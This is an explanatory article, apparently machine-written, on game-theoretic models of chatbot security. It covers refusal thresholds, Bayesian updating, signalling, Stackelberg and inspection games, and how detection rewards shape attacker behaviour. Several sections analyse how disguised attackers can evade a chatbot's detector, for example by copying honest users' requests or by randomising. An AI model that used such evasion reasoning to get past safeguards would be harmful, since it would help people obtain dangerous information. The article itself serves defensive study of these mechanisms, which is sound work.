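# Payoffs for detecting disguised attackers in game-theoretic models of chatbot security

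## The chatbot's problem and the terms of the game

Game-theoretic models of chatbot security treat a conversation as a game between a chatbot and a user whose intentions the chatbot cannot see. Suppose a user asks a medical chatbot how many sleeping tablets would be dangerous for an adult who has been drinking. A carer worried about a relative and somebody planning to poison a drinking companion might ask this in exactly the same words. The chatbot has to answer, ask a question first or decline, and the right choice depends on the user's intentions, which it cannot tell from the message.

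The Korea Times' *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks* reports that a South Korean district court sentenced the woman in August 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *Suspect used ChatGPT in planning drug killings*, police found that she had earlier asked ChatGPT about taking sleeping pills with alcohol, including "How much would be considered dangerous?" and "Could it be fatal?" The police took the questions as evidence that she meant to kill, which she denied. They read the questions after two people had died, but a chatbot receives such questions beforehand, when a nervous patient with a new prescription could have typed the same lines.

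### Players, types and payoffs

The game has two players, the user and the chatbot. "The chatbot" is shorthand for the company or hospital that runs it, because the operator, not the software, gains or loses.

In game theory, a player's type is something the player knows privately that affects the outcome. Here, the user's type is either attacker or honest user. The idea comes from older work on computer security. Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, describe a network on which a legitimate user and an intruder both ask for wider access rights. Their requests are identical, but granting the legitimate user's request helps the system, while granting the intruder's harms it. Bimaj (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Information Disclosure in Medical Chatbots*, a master's thesis from the University of Padua, applies the same structure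 to a medical chatbot.

The chatbot can allow the request, clarify (ask a question first) or refuse. An honest user just asks. An attacker can ask openly or, as a disguised attacker, write what a carer would write in order to get the answer. The disguise counts as deception under the definition that *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) takes from philosophy, which covers keeping someone from acquiring a true belief as well as planting a false one.

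A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for one player. Leaving clarification aside for a moment, the chatbot faces four outcomes:

| | The user is honest | The user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow** | The carer gets the information and can keep a relative safe | The poisoner gets the information, and somebody may die |
| **Refuse** | The carer goes without: a false alarm | The attack fails, at least through this channel |

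Clarifying postpones the choice between allowing and refusing, but it burdens users, most of whom are honest.

Since the chatbot does not know which column it is in, it has to work with expected payoffs. Write p for the probability that the user is an attacker. The expected payoff of an action is then p times its payoff with an attacker, plus (1 − p) times its payoff with an honest user. When the choice is between allowing and refusing, only two differences matter: the harm averted by refusing an attacker and the value lost by refusing an honest user. Refusing is better when

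p × (harm averted) > (1 − p) × (value lost).

The refusal threshold is the value of p at which the two sides are equal. It equals the value lost divided by the sum of the value lost and the harm averted. If the harm averted is twenty times the value lost, the threshold is 1/21, a little under 5%.

Some models add a detection reward, a credit for catching an attacker on top of the harm averted. Without it, a chatbot that refuses every question about sedatives and one that recognises a poisoner's cover story both end up in the lower right-hand cell of the table. But the first chatbot also turns away every carer, and its operator learns nothing about any of the users. The second chatbot's operator learns that a particular account belongs to an attacker, and can close the account or use the conversation to improve its detector. Bimaj's model counts it as an advantage for the chatbot to have identified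 an attacker who was behaving like a legitimate user. Detection may also matter to the attacker, because being identified can bring losses that a plain refusal does not.

Giving the chatbot an extra payoff for identifying an attacker may count the same benefit twice. If the chatbot would have refused anyway, and nobody acts on the identification, it is unclear what the extra payoff represents.

### Bayes' rule and the base rate

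To use a refusal threshold, the chatbot needs a value for p, the probability that the user is an attacker. It can revise this value after an observation using Bayes' rule. The new probability is the share of attackers among all users who would have produced the same observation.

Suppose that 1% of users are attackers, and that a detector flags 90% of attackers and 5% of honest users. Out of 10,000 users, 100 are attackers, and the detector flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are honest, and it flags 495 of those. That makes 585 flagged users, of whom 90 are attackers, or about 15%. As a formula:

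(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15.

A flagged user has only a 15% chance of being an attacker because honest users outnumber attackers 99 to 1. At that ratio, a small error rate among honest users produces more flags than a high detection rate among attackers. With these numbers, refusing a flagged user has a higher expected payoff than answering only if the harm averted by refusing an attacker is more than 5.5 times the value lost by refusing an honest user. Among users without a flag, about one in a thousand is an attacker.

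A clarifying question gives the chatbot a second observation. Suppose the answers raised suspicion at the same rates as the first message, 90% for attackers and 5% for honest users, and independently of the first flag. A user who aroused suspicion both times would then be an attacker with a probability of about 77%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because an honest user who phrased the first message alarmingly may well phrase the second one the same way. The question also gives an attacker a hint about which answers would seem innocent.

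A more basic difficulty is that the 90% figure applies only to attackers who write like those in the detector's test. If every attacker learns to write like a carer, the detector flags 5% of both groups, and a flagged user has a 1% probability of being an attacker, the same as before the flag.

### The kinds of game and equilibrium

A strategy is a player's full plan of action, and a **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. A chatbot that refuses flagged questions and a poisoner who asks openly are not in equilibrium if the poisoner could easily get the answer by rewording the question. Strategies may be random ("mixed"), such as refusing one flagged user in ten at random. Huang and Zhu note that when mixed strategies are allowed, a game with finitely many actions and no hidden information always has at least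 one Nash equilibrium.

A **Bayesian Nash equilibrium** extends the Nash equilibrium to games with hidden types. The user's strategy specifies the best action for a carer and the best action for a poisoner, while the chatbot maximises its expected payoff given p. In the simplest version, the two sides choose without seeing each other's move, as when a hospital fixes its policy on dosing questions before any message arrives.

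In a **signalling game**, chance first determines the user's type, here either a carer or a poisoner. The user, who knows the type, then sends a message. The chatbot sees the message but not the type, and acts. As Pawlick and colleagues point out, the message need not match the type, so a poisoner can pose as a night nurse.

The usual solution for such a game is a **perfect Bayesian equilibrium**. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) gives its two conditions. Each player's strategy must be the best available given that player's current beliefs, and those beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. If poisoners send the night nurse's message as often as night nurses do, the chatbot cannot treat that message as a sign of honesty. Bayes' rule does not apply to a message that nobody sends in equilibrium. Huang and Zhu's definition permits any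 belief about such a message, which is one reason a signalling game can have several equilibria.

In a **pooling equilibrium**, both types send the same message, so it doesn't help the chatbot distinguish carers from poisoners, and the chatbot has to treat them alike. If 1% of users are poisoners, refusing everybody is better than answering everybody only if the harm averted by refusing a poisoner is more than 99 times the value lost by refusing a carer. In a **separating equilibrium**, the types send different messages, and the chatbot can tell them apart. Huang and Zhu call the cases in between semi-separating.

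Separation is difficult to sustain when anyone can make the same claim without effort. If carers get an answer by describing the patient, poisoners will describe a patient too. Pawlick and colleagues review two relevant models, although in them the defender uses disguise, passing off decoy computers ("honeypots") as real ones. In the model by Carroll and Grosu (2011), disguise does not reduce the defender's payoff, and no separating equilibrium exists. Çeker and colleagues (2016) made disguise reduce the defender's payoff, and separating equilibria appeared for some parameter values. The chatbot's nearest equivalent would be a clarifying question that a real carer can answer easily but a poisoner can answer only with effort.

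A **Stackelberg game** has a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who observes it and responds. The leader predicts how the follower would respond to each possible commitment and chooses the one with the best result for the leader. Security models often make the defender the leader, on the assumption that attackers will study the defence before they act. This suits a chatbot whose refusal policy anyone can probe with test questions. It is also compatible with a signalling game, where the user moves before the chatbot, because the provider sets the policy before the user chooses a message, and the policy then determines the reply.

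### A decision rule and an equilibrium

Bimaj frames the problem as a signalling game, but the implemented chatbot uses a decision rule. It estimates p and applies fixed cut-offs to choose between allowing, clarifying and refusing. Such a rule takes the attacker's behaviour as given. In an equilibrium, the attacker responds to the chatbot's policy, so what a flag indicates about a user depends on how the chatbot treats flagged users.

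The earlier example, with the same 10,000 users, 100 attackers and detector, shows how much this matters. If, for illustration, the harm averted is twenty times the value lost, the refusal threshold is just under 5%. A flagged user has a 15% chance of being an attacker, so the chatbot should refuse flagged users and answer the rest. When attackers ask openly, this rule stops 90 of the 100 and causes 495 false alarms, which is worthwhile at these payoffs.

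Suppose attackers can disguise themselves, but doing so reduces their payoff by a tenth of what the answer is worth to them. Disguise lowers their chance of refusal from 90% to 5%, so they all adopt it. The rule then stops 5 attackers and still turns away 495 honest users, which is worse than answering everybody.

Answering everyone is not stable either, because attackers would stop disguising themselves and the flag would become informative again. In equilibrium, about 77% of attackers disguise themselves, which lowers the probability that a flagged user is an attacker to the refusal threshold. The chatbot refuses about 12% of flagged users, which is just enough to make attackers indifferent between disguising themselves and not. Refusing a flagged user then has the same expected payoff as answering one, so the detector, despite its accuracy in testing, leaves the chatbot no better off than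 if it answered everyone.

A provider does better if it can commit to a policy. Suppose it refuses a random 11% of flagged users, and attackers can see that it keeps to this. Disguise would then lower their chance of refusal by about 9 percentage points but lose them 10% of the answer's value, so they ask openly. The policy stops about 10 attackers and turns away about 54 honest users, which is a clear gain if stopping one attacker is worth turning away twenty honest users. Without the commitment, the policy would not last, because once attackers ask openly, the chatbot does best to refuse every flagged user, and attackers who foresee that go back to disguise.

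Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that firms usually have lower costs when they use game theory rather than decision theory to configure software that detects break-ins, because decision theory often makes the software too strict or too lax. Their later paper, *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004), reaches the same result for fraud detection, except when both sides move simultaneously and the two methods recommend similar settings. In that case, decision theory leads to the same or lower costs.

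Both papers concede that the game-theoretic method needs the users' own gains and losses, which are difficult to estimate, whereas decision theory needs only the probability of an attack. In the example above, the provider would have to know that disguise reduces an attacker's payoff by a tenth of the answer's value, and it is not obvious where the provider would get that number.

*Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, a reply in the same journal, disputes that game theory is required. It argues that decision analysis can handle strategic interaction just as well in many settings, and gives equivalence results for those settings. This seems compatible with the example, where the decision rule failed because it held the attackers' behaviour fixed. An analyst who let that behaviour vary with the policy would have avoided the mistake with either method.

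Zhu acknowledges that behaviour may not converge to an equilibrium when threats change and the players are still learning. In the example, behaviour would settle with the share of disguised attackers at 77%, but if a provider replaces its model every few months, attackers may never reach that share.

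## How security games price blocked attacks, missed attacks and false alarms

Network security researchers assigned payoffs to blocked attacks, missed attacks and false alarms before anyone built such a game for a chatbot. In some of their games the defender gains from blocking an attack, while in others a block is worth zero because nothing bad has happened. Some games penalize the defender for a false alarm, and some have no honest users. Only some of these choices affect which users the defender turns away, and a simple rule identifies them.

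### The two differences behind the refusal threshold

The refusal threshold depends on the harm averted by refusing an attacker and the value lost by refusing an honest user. Each of these is a difference between two payoffs:

D_A = (payoff of refusing an attacker) − (payoff of allowing an attacker)

D_H = (payoff of allowing an honest user) − (payoff of refusing an honest user)

In these terms, the refusal threshold is

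D_H / (D_H + D_A).

Only the differences matter, so adding 100 to both payoffs for attackers has no effect, because the 100 cancels in D_A. Doubling all four payoffs has no effect either, because the 2 cancels in the fraction. Elkan (2001) derives the threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any decision between two classes where the two kinds of error are not equally bad. Both differences must be positive for the threshold to be useful. If refusing an honest user were as good for the defender as answering one, the defender would do best to refuse everybody.

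Suppose that a successful attack does harm k = 1 and that serving an honest user is worth r = 2. (The harm is unrealistically small, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) Here are three ways of writing down the payoffs:

| | Attacker refused | Attacker allowed | Honest user allowed | Honest user refused | D_A | D_H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal is worth zero | 0 | −1 | +2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
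| Credits and penalties for both types | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| The same, without the penalty for a false alarm | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |

With credits and penalties for both types of user, the defender counts the harm of an attack twice, as a loss when the attack succeeds and as a gain when it fails. This does not distort the defender's decision, because the value of serving an honest user also counts twice. Without the −2 penalty for a false alarm, that value counts only once. The defender would then refuse a user with a 60% probability of being an attacker instead of answering, although the actual harm and value of service have not changed.

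Crediting the defender with k for each blocked attack, without a matching penalty for false alarms, lowers the blocking threshold from r / (r + k) to r / (r + 2k). A defender who believed attacks were twice as harmful as they are would use the same threshold. If k is twenty times r, the threshold falls from 4.8% to 2.4%.

Crediting the defender for a blocked attack is easier to justify when the credit represents a benefit other than the harm averted. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card transactions. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction, because this may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest, and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because this annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate transaction earns 2% of its amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount.

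For a $10 purchase, these payoffs give a refusal threshold of 40%, compared with 67% without the $20 credit. For a $1,000 purchase, the threshold is about 3.8% with or without the credit. A fixed credit for catching a fraudster therefore matters most when little is at stake. Similarly, a fixed detection reward for a chatbot would lower the threshold most for questions where a wrong answer does little harm, which the operator probably would not intend.

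Elkan also warns against measuring payoffs from different baselines. In a dataset of German loan applicants, the stated costs are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for rejecting someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But a bank that denies a loan has the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two denials should have the same payoff.

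This mistake doesn't affect the decision on any particular loan, since the threshold is 1/6 with either the original or the corrected numbers, but it does affect totals. Elkan compares four customers, one for each combination of decision and outcome, with four customers who all borrow and repay. The bank is 8 units better off with the second group, but the dataset's costs show a difference of only 6. So payoffs that work for deciding about one user may be misleading for comparing two policies, if the policies attract different mixes of users.

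### Monitoring with an imperfect detector

*A Bayesian game approach for intrusion detection in wireless ad hoc networks* (Liu, Comaniciu and Man, 2006) models a network in which devices relay one another's messages without a central station. A device cannot tell whether its neighbour is malicious. Each device can run software to detect attacks, but this uses energy, so it has to decide when monitoring is worthwhile.

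The defender's payoffs depend on four quantities: the value of the asset under protection, the detection rate α, the false-alarm rate β and the cost of monitoring. Writing k for the asset's value, which is also the harm from a successful attack, and c for the cost of monitoring, they are:

| | The neighbour attacks | The neighbour does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor** | αk − (1 − α)k − c | −βk − c |
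| **Do not monitor** | −k | 0 |

The defender gains k for an attack it detects and loses k for one it misses. It also loses k for a false alarm, so its expected loss from monitoring an honest neighbour is βk, where β is the probability of a false alarm, plus the payoff deducted for monitoring. The defender gets zero if it leaves a peaceful neighbour unmonitored. An honest neighbour always gets zero, even when it sets off an alarm.

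Monitoring takes the place of refusing here, and the same rule gives the probability above which it pays:

(βk + c) / ((2α + β)k).

The detector from the earlier example flags 90% of attackers and 5% of honest users. If monitoring costs 2% of the asset's value, the defender should monitor any neighbour with more than a 3.8% probability of being an attacker. The threshold would be 7.4% if detecting an attack were worth zero instead of k. The 2 in front of α is there because blocked attacks are credited twice, and nothing in the payoffs for honest neighbours offsets it.

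Setting the penalty for a false alarm equal to the value of the asset is also questionable. It simplifies the model by making every payoff except the monitoring cost a multiple of k, but for a medical chatbot it would mean that turning away a carer is as bad as helping a poisoner. This penalty makes the defender too reluctant to act, while the double crediting makes it too eager, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

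### The same request from an attacker and an honest user

Huang and Zhu's game about requests for wider access rights is closer to the chatbot's problem, because the honest user wants something that the defender can withhold. In the notation used here, the payoffs are as follows, with the defender's first and the user's second:

| | An attacker makes the request | An honest user makes the request |
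|---|---|---|
| **Permit** | −k, +k | +r, +r |
| **Restrict** | +b, −b | −r, −r |

If the user requests nothing, both sides get zero. A false alarm is expensive in this game: the defender forgoes r and loses another r on top, so D_H is 2r. D_A is k + b, and the refusal threshold is

2r / (2r + k + b).

When b equals k, as in the symmetric example above, the threshold reduces to r / (r + k). When b is smaller than k, the threshold is higher and the defender is more lenient. With k = 1, r = 2 and no credit for a block (b = 0), it would be 4/5. Whether this is too lenient depends on whether a false alarm harms the defender beyond the lost benefit of the request. It might, for example, if an employee locked out of a system complains or falls behind with other work.

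Huang and Zhu do not explain what b stands for in the basic version of their game. In an extended version, they make b larger for a well-trained defender, who inspects log files more often and is more likely to learn something useful from the attacker's behaviour. At least part of b is therefore a reward for detection, although the defender receives it for restricting the request.

The chapter also contains a case study of a three-stage attack on a chemical plant, where the payoffs change from stage to stage. In the first stage, the attacker emails a malicious link, and the defender can install software that analyses emails on one of two computers. If the software catches the attacker, the attacker receives a penalty, but the defender gets no reward and still bears the cost of the software. In the last stage, the defender decides whether to monitor access to the plant's sensors, and earns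 a separate reward for monitoring an attacker because the data are informative.

The payoffs in that last stage seem to have the kind of fault Elkan describes. If the defender does not monitor, its payoff is what the plant earns, which is lower when an attacker has tampered with the sensors. If it monitors an attacker, its payoff is the monitoring reward minus the cost, which omits the plant's earnings.

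Suppose the plant earns 100 in normal operation and 90 under attack, monitoring costs 2, and the monitoring reward is 5. These numbers satisfy Huang and Zhu's stated assumptions. Monitoring a known attacker would then be worth 3 (5 − 2) and ignoring the attacker would be worth 90, so ignoring the attacker would be better. If both payoffs were measured as changes from normal operation, they would be +3 and −10, and monitoring would be better. The error changes the decision here, unlike in the loan example, because the plant's earnings are left out of the payoff for monitoring but included in the payoff for ignoring the attacker.

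### Payoffs that build up over time

*Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) models an organisation whose clients and attackers enter through the same gateway. The defender sees security alerts but not the intrusion. At each step it either waits or takes the next in a fixed series of defensive actions. The series starts with the action that lowers the defender's payoff least and ends with closing the gateway to everybody.

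With n actions left, the defender's payoff for one step is:

| | An intrusion is under way | There is no intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | +(stopping reward) / n | −(action cost) / n |
| **Wait** | −(intrusion loss) | 0 |

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) uses the same payoffs. Dividing by n, the number of actions left, makes early actions count for less than later ones. The penalty for a false alarm with three actions left is a third of the penalty with one left. The payoff is also zero if the attacker voluntarily stops the intrusion.

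The defender receives the stopping reward for acting during an intrusion, whether or not the action stops it. Unless it was the defender's last action, the intrusion may well continue. The loss from a missed attack recurs at every step until the intrusion ends, so the total is not fixed. This recurring loss would suit a chatbot whose attacker collects harmful information over a long conversation better than one whose attacker needs a single answer.

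The defender incurs a penalty for cutting off clients only when the alarm is false. If it closes the gateway during an intrusion, it cuts off the same clients without a penalty, unless the modeller has already deducted their loss from the stopping reward. The defender also earns a reward for acting against an intrusion and incurs a penalty for waiting during one, but receives nothing for a quiet step in which clients get their service. This asymmetry lowered the threshold to 1/2 in the example with k = 1 and r = 2. It need not bias the result, since the modeller can set the three amounts freely, but setting each to the full harm or the full value of service would make the defender act too readily.

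Hammar and Stadler prove that optimal strategies in their game have threshold properties. But the simple formula does not give the optimal threshold, because it covers only one step. A defender who acts now has fewer actions left, and one who waits will see more alerts before deciding.

### Covered and uncovered targets

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender has too few guards for all the places an attacker might choose, and commits to a random schedule of patrols. Pawlick and colleagues mention two applications of game theory to physical security, ARMOR at Los Angeles airport and PROTECT for patrols in the port of Boston. The usual payoffs depend on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard is covering it at the time. For each target there are four numbers:

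| | The attacked target is covered | The attacked target is uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender** | +b | −k |
| **Attacker** | −f | +g |

The attacker gains g from a successful attack and loses f when caught. If guards cover a target with probability x, the defender's expected payoff from an attack on it is xb − (1 − x)k, where b is the defender's gain from a blocked attack and k is the loss from a missed one. The modeller can set b to zero, so that blocking an attack only avoids a loss. Targets that nobody attacks add nothing to the defender's payoff.

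These payoffs leave out honest users, so a false alarm carries no penalty. Only a shortage of guards keeps the defender from covering every target. This is reasonable for patrols, since a guard who walks past innocent passengers does them little harm. But a chatbot can refuse any number of requests. If D_H were zero, its refusal threshold would also be zero, and it would refuse everybody. A chatbot model therefore also needs payoffs for encounters with honest users.

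Stackelberg games also show the limits of the rule about differences, which assumes that the defender's choice doesn't affect who attacks or where. When attackers respond to the defender's policy, the levels of the payoffs can matter as well as the differences. Suppose an airport's security team adds 10 to both of its payoffs at Terminal A. Covering A is worth no more than before, because the difference between the two payoffs hasn't changed. But the defender now prefers an attack at A to the same attack at Terminal B, so it may reduce patrols at A to attract the attacker there.

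### What zero-sum payoffs leave out

Hammar and Stadler's game is zero-sum, so the attacker's payoff is the defender's with the sign reversed. Huang and Zhu recommend this assumption as a worst-case analysis for defenders who do not know what an attacker stands to gain. A good argument for it is that a defender who chooses the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff in a zero-sum game will get at least that much, on average, against any attacker in the model, whatever the attacker wants. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the payoffs assigned to the defender, and the zero-sum assumption does not predict what a real attacker will do.

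In Hammar and Stadler's game, the clients are not players, and an honest user's inconvenience counts only as a loss to the defender. Because the game is zero-sum, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses by a false alarm, even before any intrusion has begun. The attacker therefore has a reason to hold back while the defender wastes actions on clients. That would be realistic for someone who wants to disrupt the service, but a poisoner gains nothing when a chatbot turns away a carer. Huang and Zhu's access game avoids this problem because it is zero-sum only between the defender and the attacker. The defender and the honest user gain and lose together.

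A zero-sum model cannot represent a benefit of detection that is not also a loss to the attacker. When Huang and Zhu's defender restricts an attacker's request, the defender gains b and the attacker loses b. If b includes what the defender learns from its log files, better log analysis increases the attacker's penalty, which strengthens the deterrent in the model even if nothing has changed for the attacker. In reality, the defender's gain and the attacker's loss are largely unrelated. An attacker with a disposable account may lose almost nothing when identified, while one who faces prosecution may lose far more than the defender gains. A model therefore needs separate values for the defender's gain, b, and the attacker's penalty, f.

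*Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) treats protecting assets and detecting attacks as separate goals in its classification of deceptive defences. A single payoff for a blocked attack combines the two, so it is difficult to tell how much of the payoff is for detection.

The email stage of Huang and Zhu's case study illustrates another way to represent detection. The defender creates profiles of fictitious employees. Honest users have no reason to write to them, so an email to one of these profiles identifies an attacker with almost no risk of a false alarm. The defender receives no reward for the detection itself, but the attacker ends up in a decoy system and can do less damage in later stages. The benefit of detection is therefore the harm averted in those stages, and the modeller does not have to choose a value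 for b.

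## What equilibrium does to a reward for detection

A detection reward makes the defender refuse more users if attackers don't change their behaviour. When attackers respond to the reward, it can change how they behave and leave the defender's behaviour the same. The simplest model with this property is the inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to check someone who may be breaking a rule.

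### The inspection game

The defender either inspects, at cost c, or does not. For a chatbot, inspecting could mean asking a clarifying question or passing the conversation to a human reviewer. The attacker either attacks or behaves, and neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. An inspection always catches an attack. With the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second, the game is:

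| | The attacker attacks | The attacker behaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | b − c, −f | −c, 0 |
| **Do not inspect** | −k, +g | 0, 0 |

As long as c is less than b + k, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender always inspects, the attacker behaves, so the inspections find nothing and the defender does better to stop. If the defender stops inspecting, the attacker attacks, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium both sides therefore randomise, and each will do so only if its own two actions have the same expected payoff.

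Write a for the probability of an attack. Inspecting gives the defender ab − c on average, and not inspecting gives −ak. These are equal when

a = c / (b + k).

Write q for the probability of an inspection. Attacking gives the attacker (1 − q)g − qf on average, and behaving gives zero. These are equal when

q = g / (g + f).

In equilibrium, the attack rate depends only on the defender's payoffs, and the inspection rate only on the attacker's. Suppose c = 1 and k = 10. Without a detection reward, the attack rate is 10%. Raising the reward b from 0 to 10 halves the attack rate to 5% and leaves the inspection rate unchanged. If attacks stayed at 10%, the defender with the larger reward would inspect every time, so attackers cut back until the defender does equally well by inspecting or not.

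A defender who values each catch more therefore catches fewer attackers. If g equals f, the defender inspects half the time and catches an attacker in 5% of encounters without the reward and 2.5% with it. A provider that judged the reward by the number of attackers caught would conclude that the reward had failed.

These figures assume that every user is a potential attacker. If instead only 1% of users are attackers and the rest always behave, the attack rate cannot exceed 1%, well below the 10% threshold at which inspecting becomes worthwhile. The defender therefore never inspects, and every attacker attacks. A reward of 10 lowers the threshold to 5%, which is still too high to change either side's behavior. The reward has no effect until it exceeds 90, nine times the harm from a successful attack. Reducing the payoff lost to each inspection to c = 0.1 also lowers the threshold to 1%, without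 any reward.

If checks are free, the formula gives an attack rate of zero for any b. When every user is an attacker, the access game by Huang and Zhu is an example. They write that the defender prefers to permit access if nobody has asked for it, but the defender's payoff is then zero either way, so restricting access is never worse.

### Attackers with nothing to lose

With f = 0, the formula gives an inspection rate of 100%. The attacker gains from every attack that escapes inspection and loses nothing on the others, so it never has a reason to behave. The defender can still block every attack by inspecting everybody, but attackers may as well keep trying. Raising b does not discourage them, because a reward for detection does not by itself penalize the attacker. Attackers with disposable accounts come close to f = 0.

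A small penalty may not be enough either, because the defender then has to inspect very often. If a provider's staff can review only 20% of conversations, the penalty f must be at least four times g. With a smaller penalty, attacking is still worthwhile even when staff review as many conversations as they can, however much the provider values catching attackers.

Disguise has a similar effect if it lets some attacks pass inspection. If an inspection catches an attack with probability d, the defender must inspect with probability g / (d(g + f)), and the attack rate rises to c / (d(b + k)). When g equals f, deterrence requires a 50% chance of exposure, so a clarifying question that exposes 40% of attackers cannot deter them even if the chatbot asks it every time.

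### The dispute over penalties

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used the inspection game to argue that heavier penalties do not reduce crime. His example is a driver who may meet the police. When the fine for speeding rises, drivers slow down at first, but the police notice and patrol less, and drivers speed up again. At the new equilibrium, speeding is as common as before and patrols are rarer. A decision-theoretic analysis would predict less speeding because it treats the chance of meeting the police like the chance of rain. Tsebelis calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island.

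The attack rate does not depend on f. Suppose that b = 0 and f rises from g to 9g. The inspection rate falls from 50% to 10% while the attack rate stays at 10%, so successful attacks increase from 5% to 9% of encounters. The defender is no better off, because the extra harm exactly cancels the benefit of inspecting less.

Tsebelis reaches the same conclusion about welfare programmes that make obeying the law more attractive, since they too change only the offender's payoffs. He extends the argument to regulated firms, economic sanctions and subordinates in an organisation. He concludes that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the monitoring agency's payoffs. A detection reward does this, so his argument supports having one, provided the attacker also has something to lose.

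His empirical evidence is weaker than the theory. As indirect support, he cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter. But that finding is equally compatible with a modest deterrent effect that the data were too poor to reveal.

Tsebelis restated the case in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), and several replies followed. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argues that the game should be treated as a repeated game. Repetition could give the defender a reason to keep inspecting when attacks are rare, because attackers would notice if the inspections stopped. A defender who cares about later rounds may prefer to carry out a few fruitless inspections now.

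A higher penalty still leaves the overall attack rate at c / (b + k) when the defender faces many attackers who differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Each attacker attacks if the inspection rate is below that attacker's own value of g / (g + f). When the penalty rises, some stop attacking, the defender inspects less, and others start, until the overall attack rate returns to its earlier level. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, likewise reports that his result holds in a model where both sides are uncertain about each other and in one with more than two strategies.

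The result fails when the defender is short of staff. If a provider already reviews as many conversations as it can and would like to review more, it will not cut back when the penalty rises, so the higher penalty reduces attacks. This shortage may well be normal for a large chatbot service.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, find that when both sides move at once, Tsebelis's result holds only if the available policies are discrete and the payoff changes are small enough. In the game above, for example, a large enough reward for good behaviour would make even an undetected attack unattractive, so attacks would stop.

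Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other objection is that the result does not hold when the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis had claimed that it does, reasoning that if the police patrol more than the equilibrium rate, drivers stop speeding and the police then want to patrol less. But a defender who has made a binding commitment cannot cut back, so they seem to be right on this point.

None of this answers Tsebelis's criticism of the decision-theoretic argument. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that his critique had "weathered the storm" of commentary. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, and others have used experiments to study whether people behave as the inspection game predicts.

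### Attackers who copy honest users

In the inspection game, an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to stop attacking. A disguised attacker can instead choose an attack that resembles honest use. The closer the resemblance, the more false alarms the defender must accept to catch the attack.

Suppose a provider reviews conversations about sedatives after the chatbot has answered, and can flag an account as an attacker's. Of 1,900 honest users, 1,330 make brief requests, 380 make detailed ones and 190 make exhaustive ones. There are also 100 attackers, who gain 1 from the answer to a brief request, 2 from the answer to a detailed one and 3 from the answer to an exhaustive one. Being flagged lowers an attacker's payoff by 4, and each false alarm lowers the provider's payoff by 1. The provider's reward for flagging an attacker is b.

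Suppose b, the reward for detecting an attacker, is 5. If all 100 attackers made exhaustive requests, the provider would flag every such request, and the attackers would do better with detailed ones. In equilibrium, 38 attackers make exhaustive requests, because 38 rewards of 5 equal the loss from 190 false alarms. The other 62 make detailed requests, which is too few for the provider to gain by flagging detailed requests. The provider flags a quarter of the exhaustive requests, which lowers their expected value to an attacker from 3 to 2, the value of a detailed request.

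When b is 10, the number of attackers making exhaustive requests halves to 19, while 38 make detailed requests and 43 make brief ones. The ratio of exhaustive to detailed requests is now one to two among attackers, the same as among honest users. The provider flags half of the exhaustive requests and a quarter of the detailed ones. It can do this by choosing a threshold at random for each conversation. Half the time it flags nothing, a quarter of the time it flags only exhaustive requests, and a quarter of the time it flags both exhaustive and detailed requests.

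For any kind of request that the provider flags only some of the time,

number of attackers = number of honest users × (cost of a false alarm / b).

The attackers copy the honest distribution over that range, because any kind of request they overused would be worth flagging every time. A larger penalty for false alarms protects them, and a larger detection reward leads them to make milder requests. In 2017, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio analysed a more general game of this kind, in which the attacker also copies the honest distribution and the defender randomises its threshold.

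Raising the reward b from 5 to 10 doubles the average number of attackers the provider flags, from 9.5 to 19, but quadruples the number of honest users it flags, from 47.5 to 190. In both cases the rewards exactly offset the losses from false alarms, so flagging brings no net benefit directly. The provider gains because attackers ask for less, which lowers the average value of the answers they obtain from 2.38 to 1.76. If a poisoner needs only a brief answer, the provider gains very little in return for the extra false alarms. If being flagged did not hurt attackers, they would all make exhaustive requests at any value of b.

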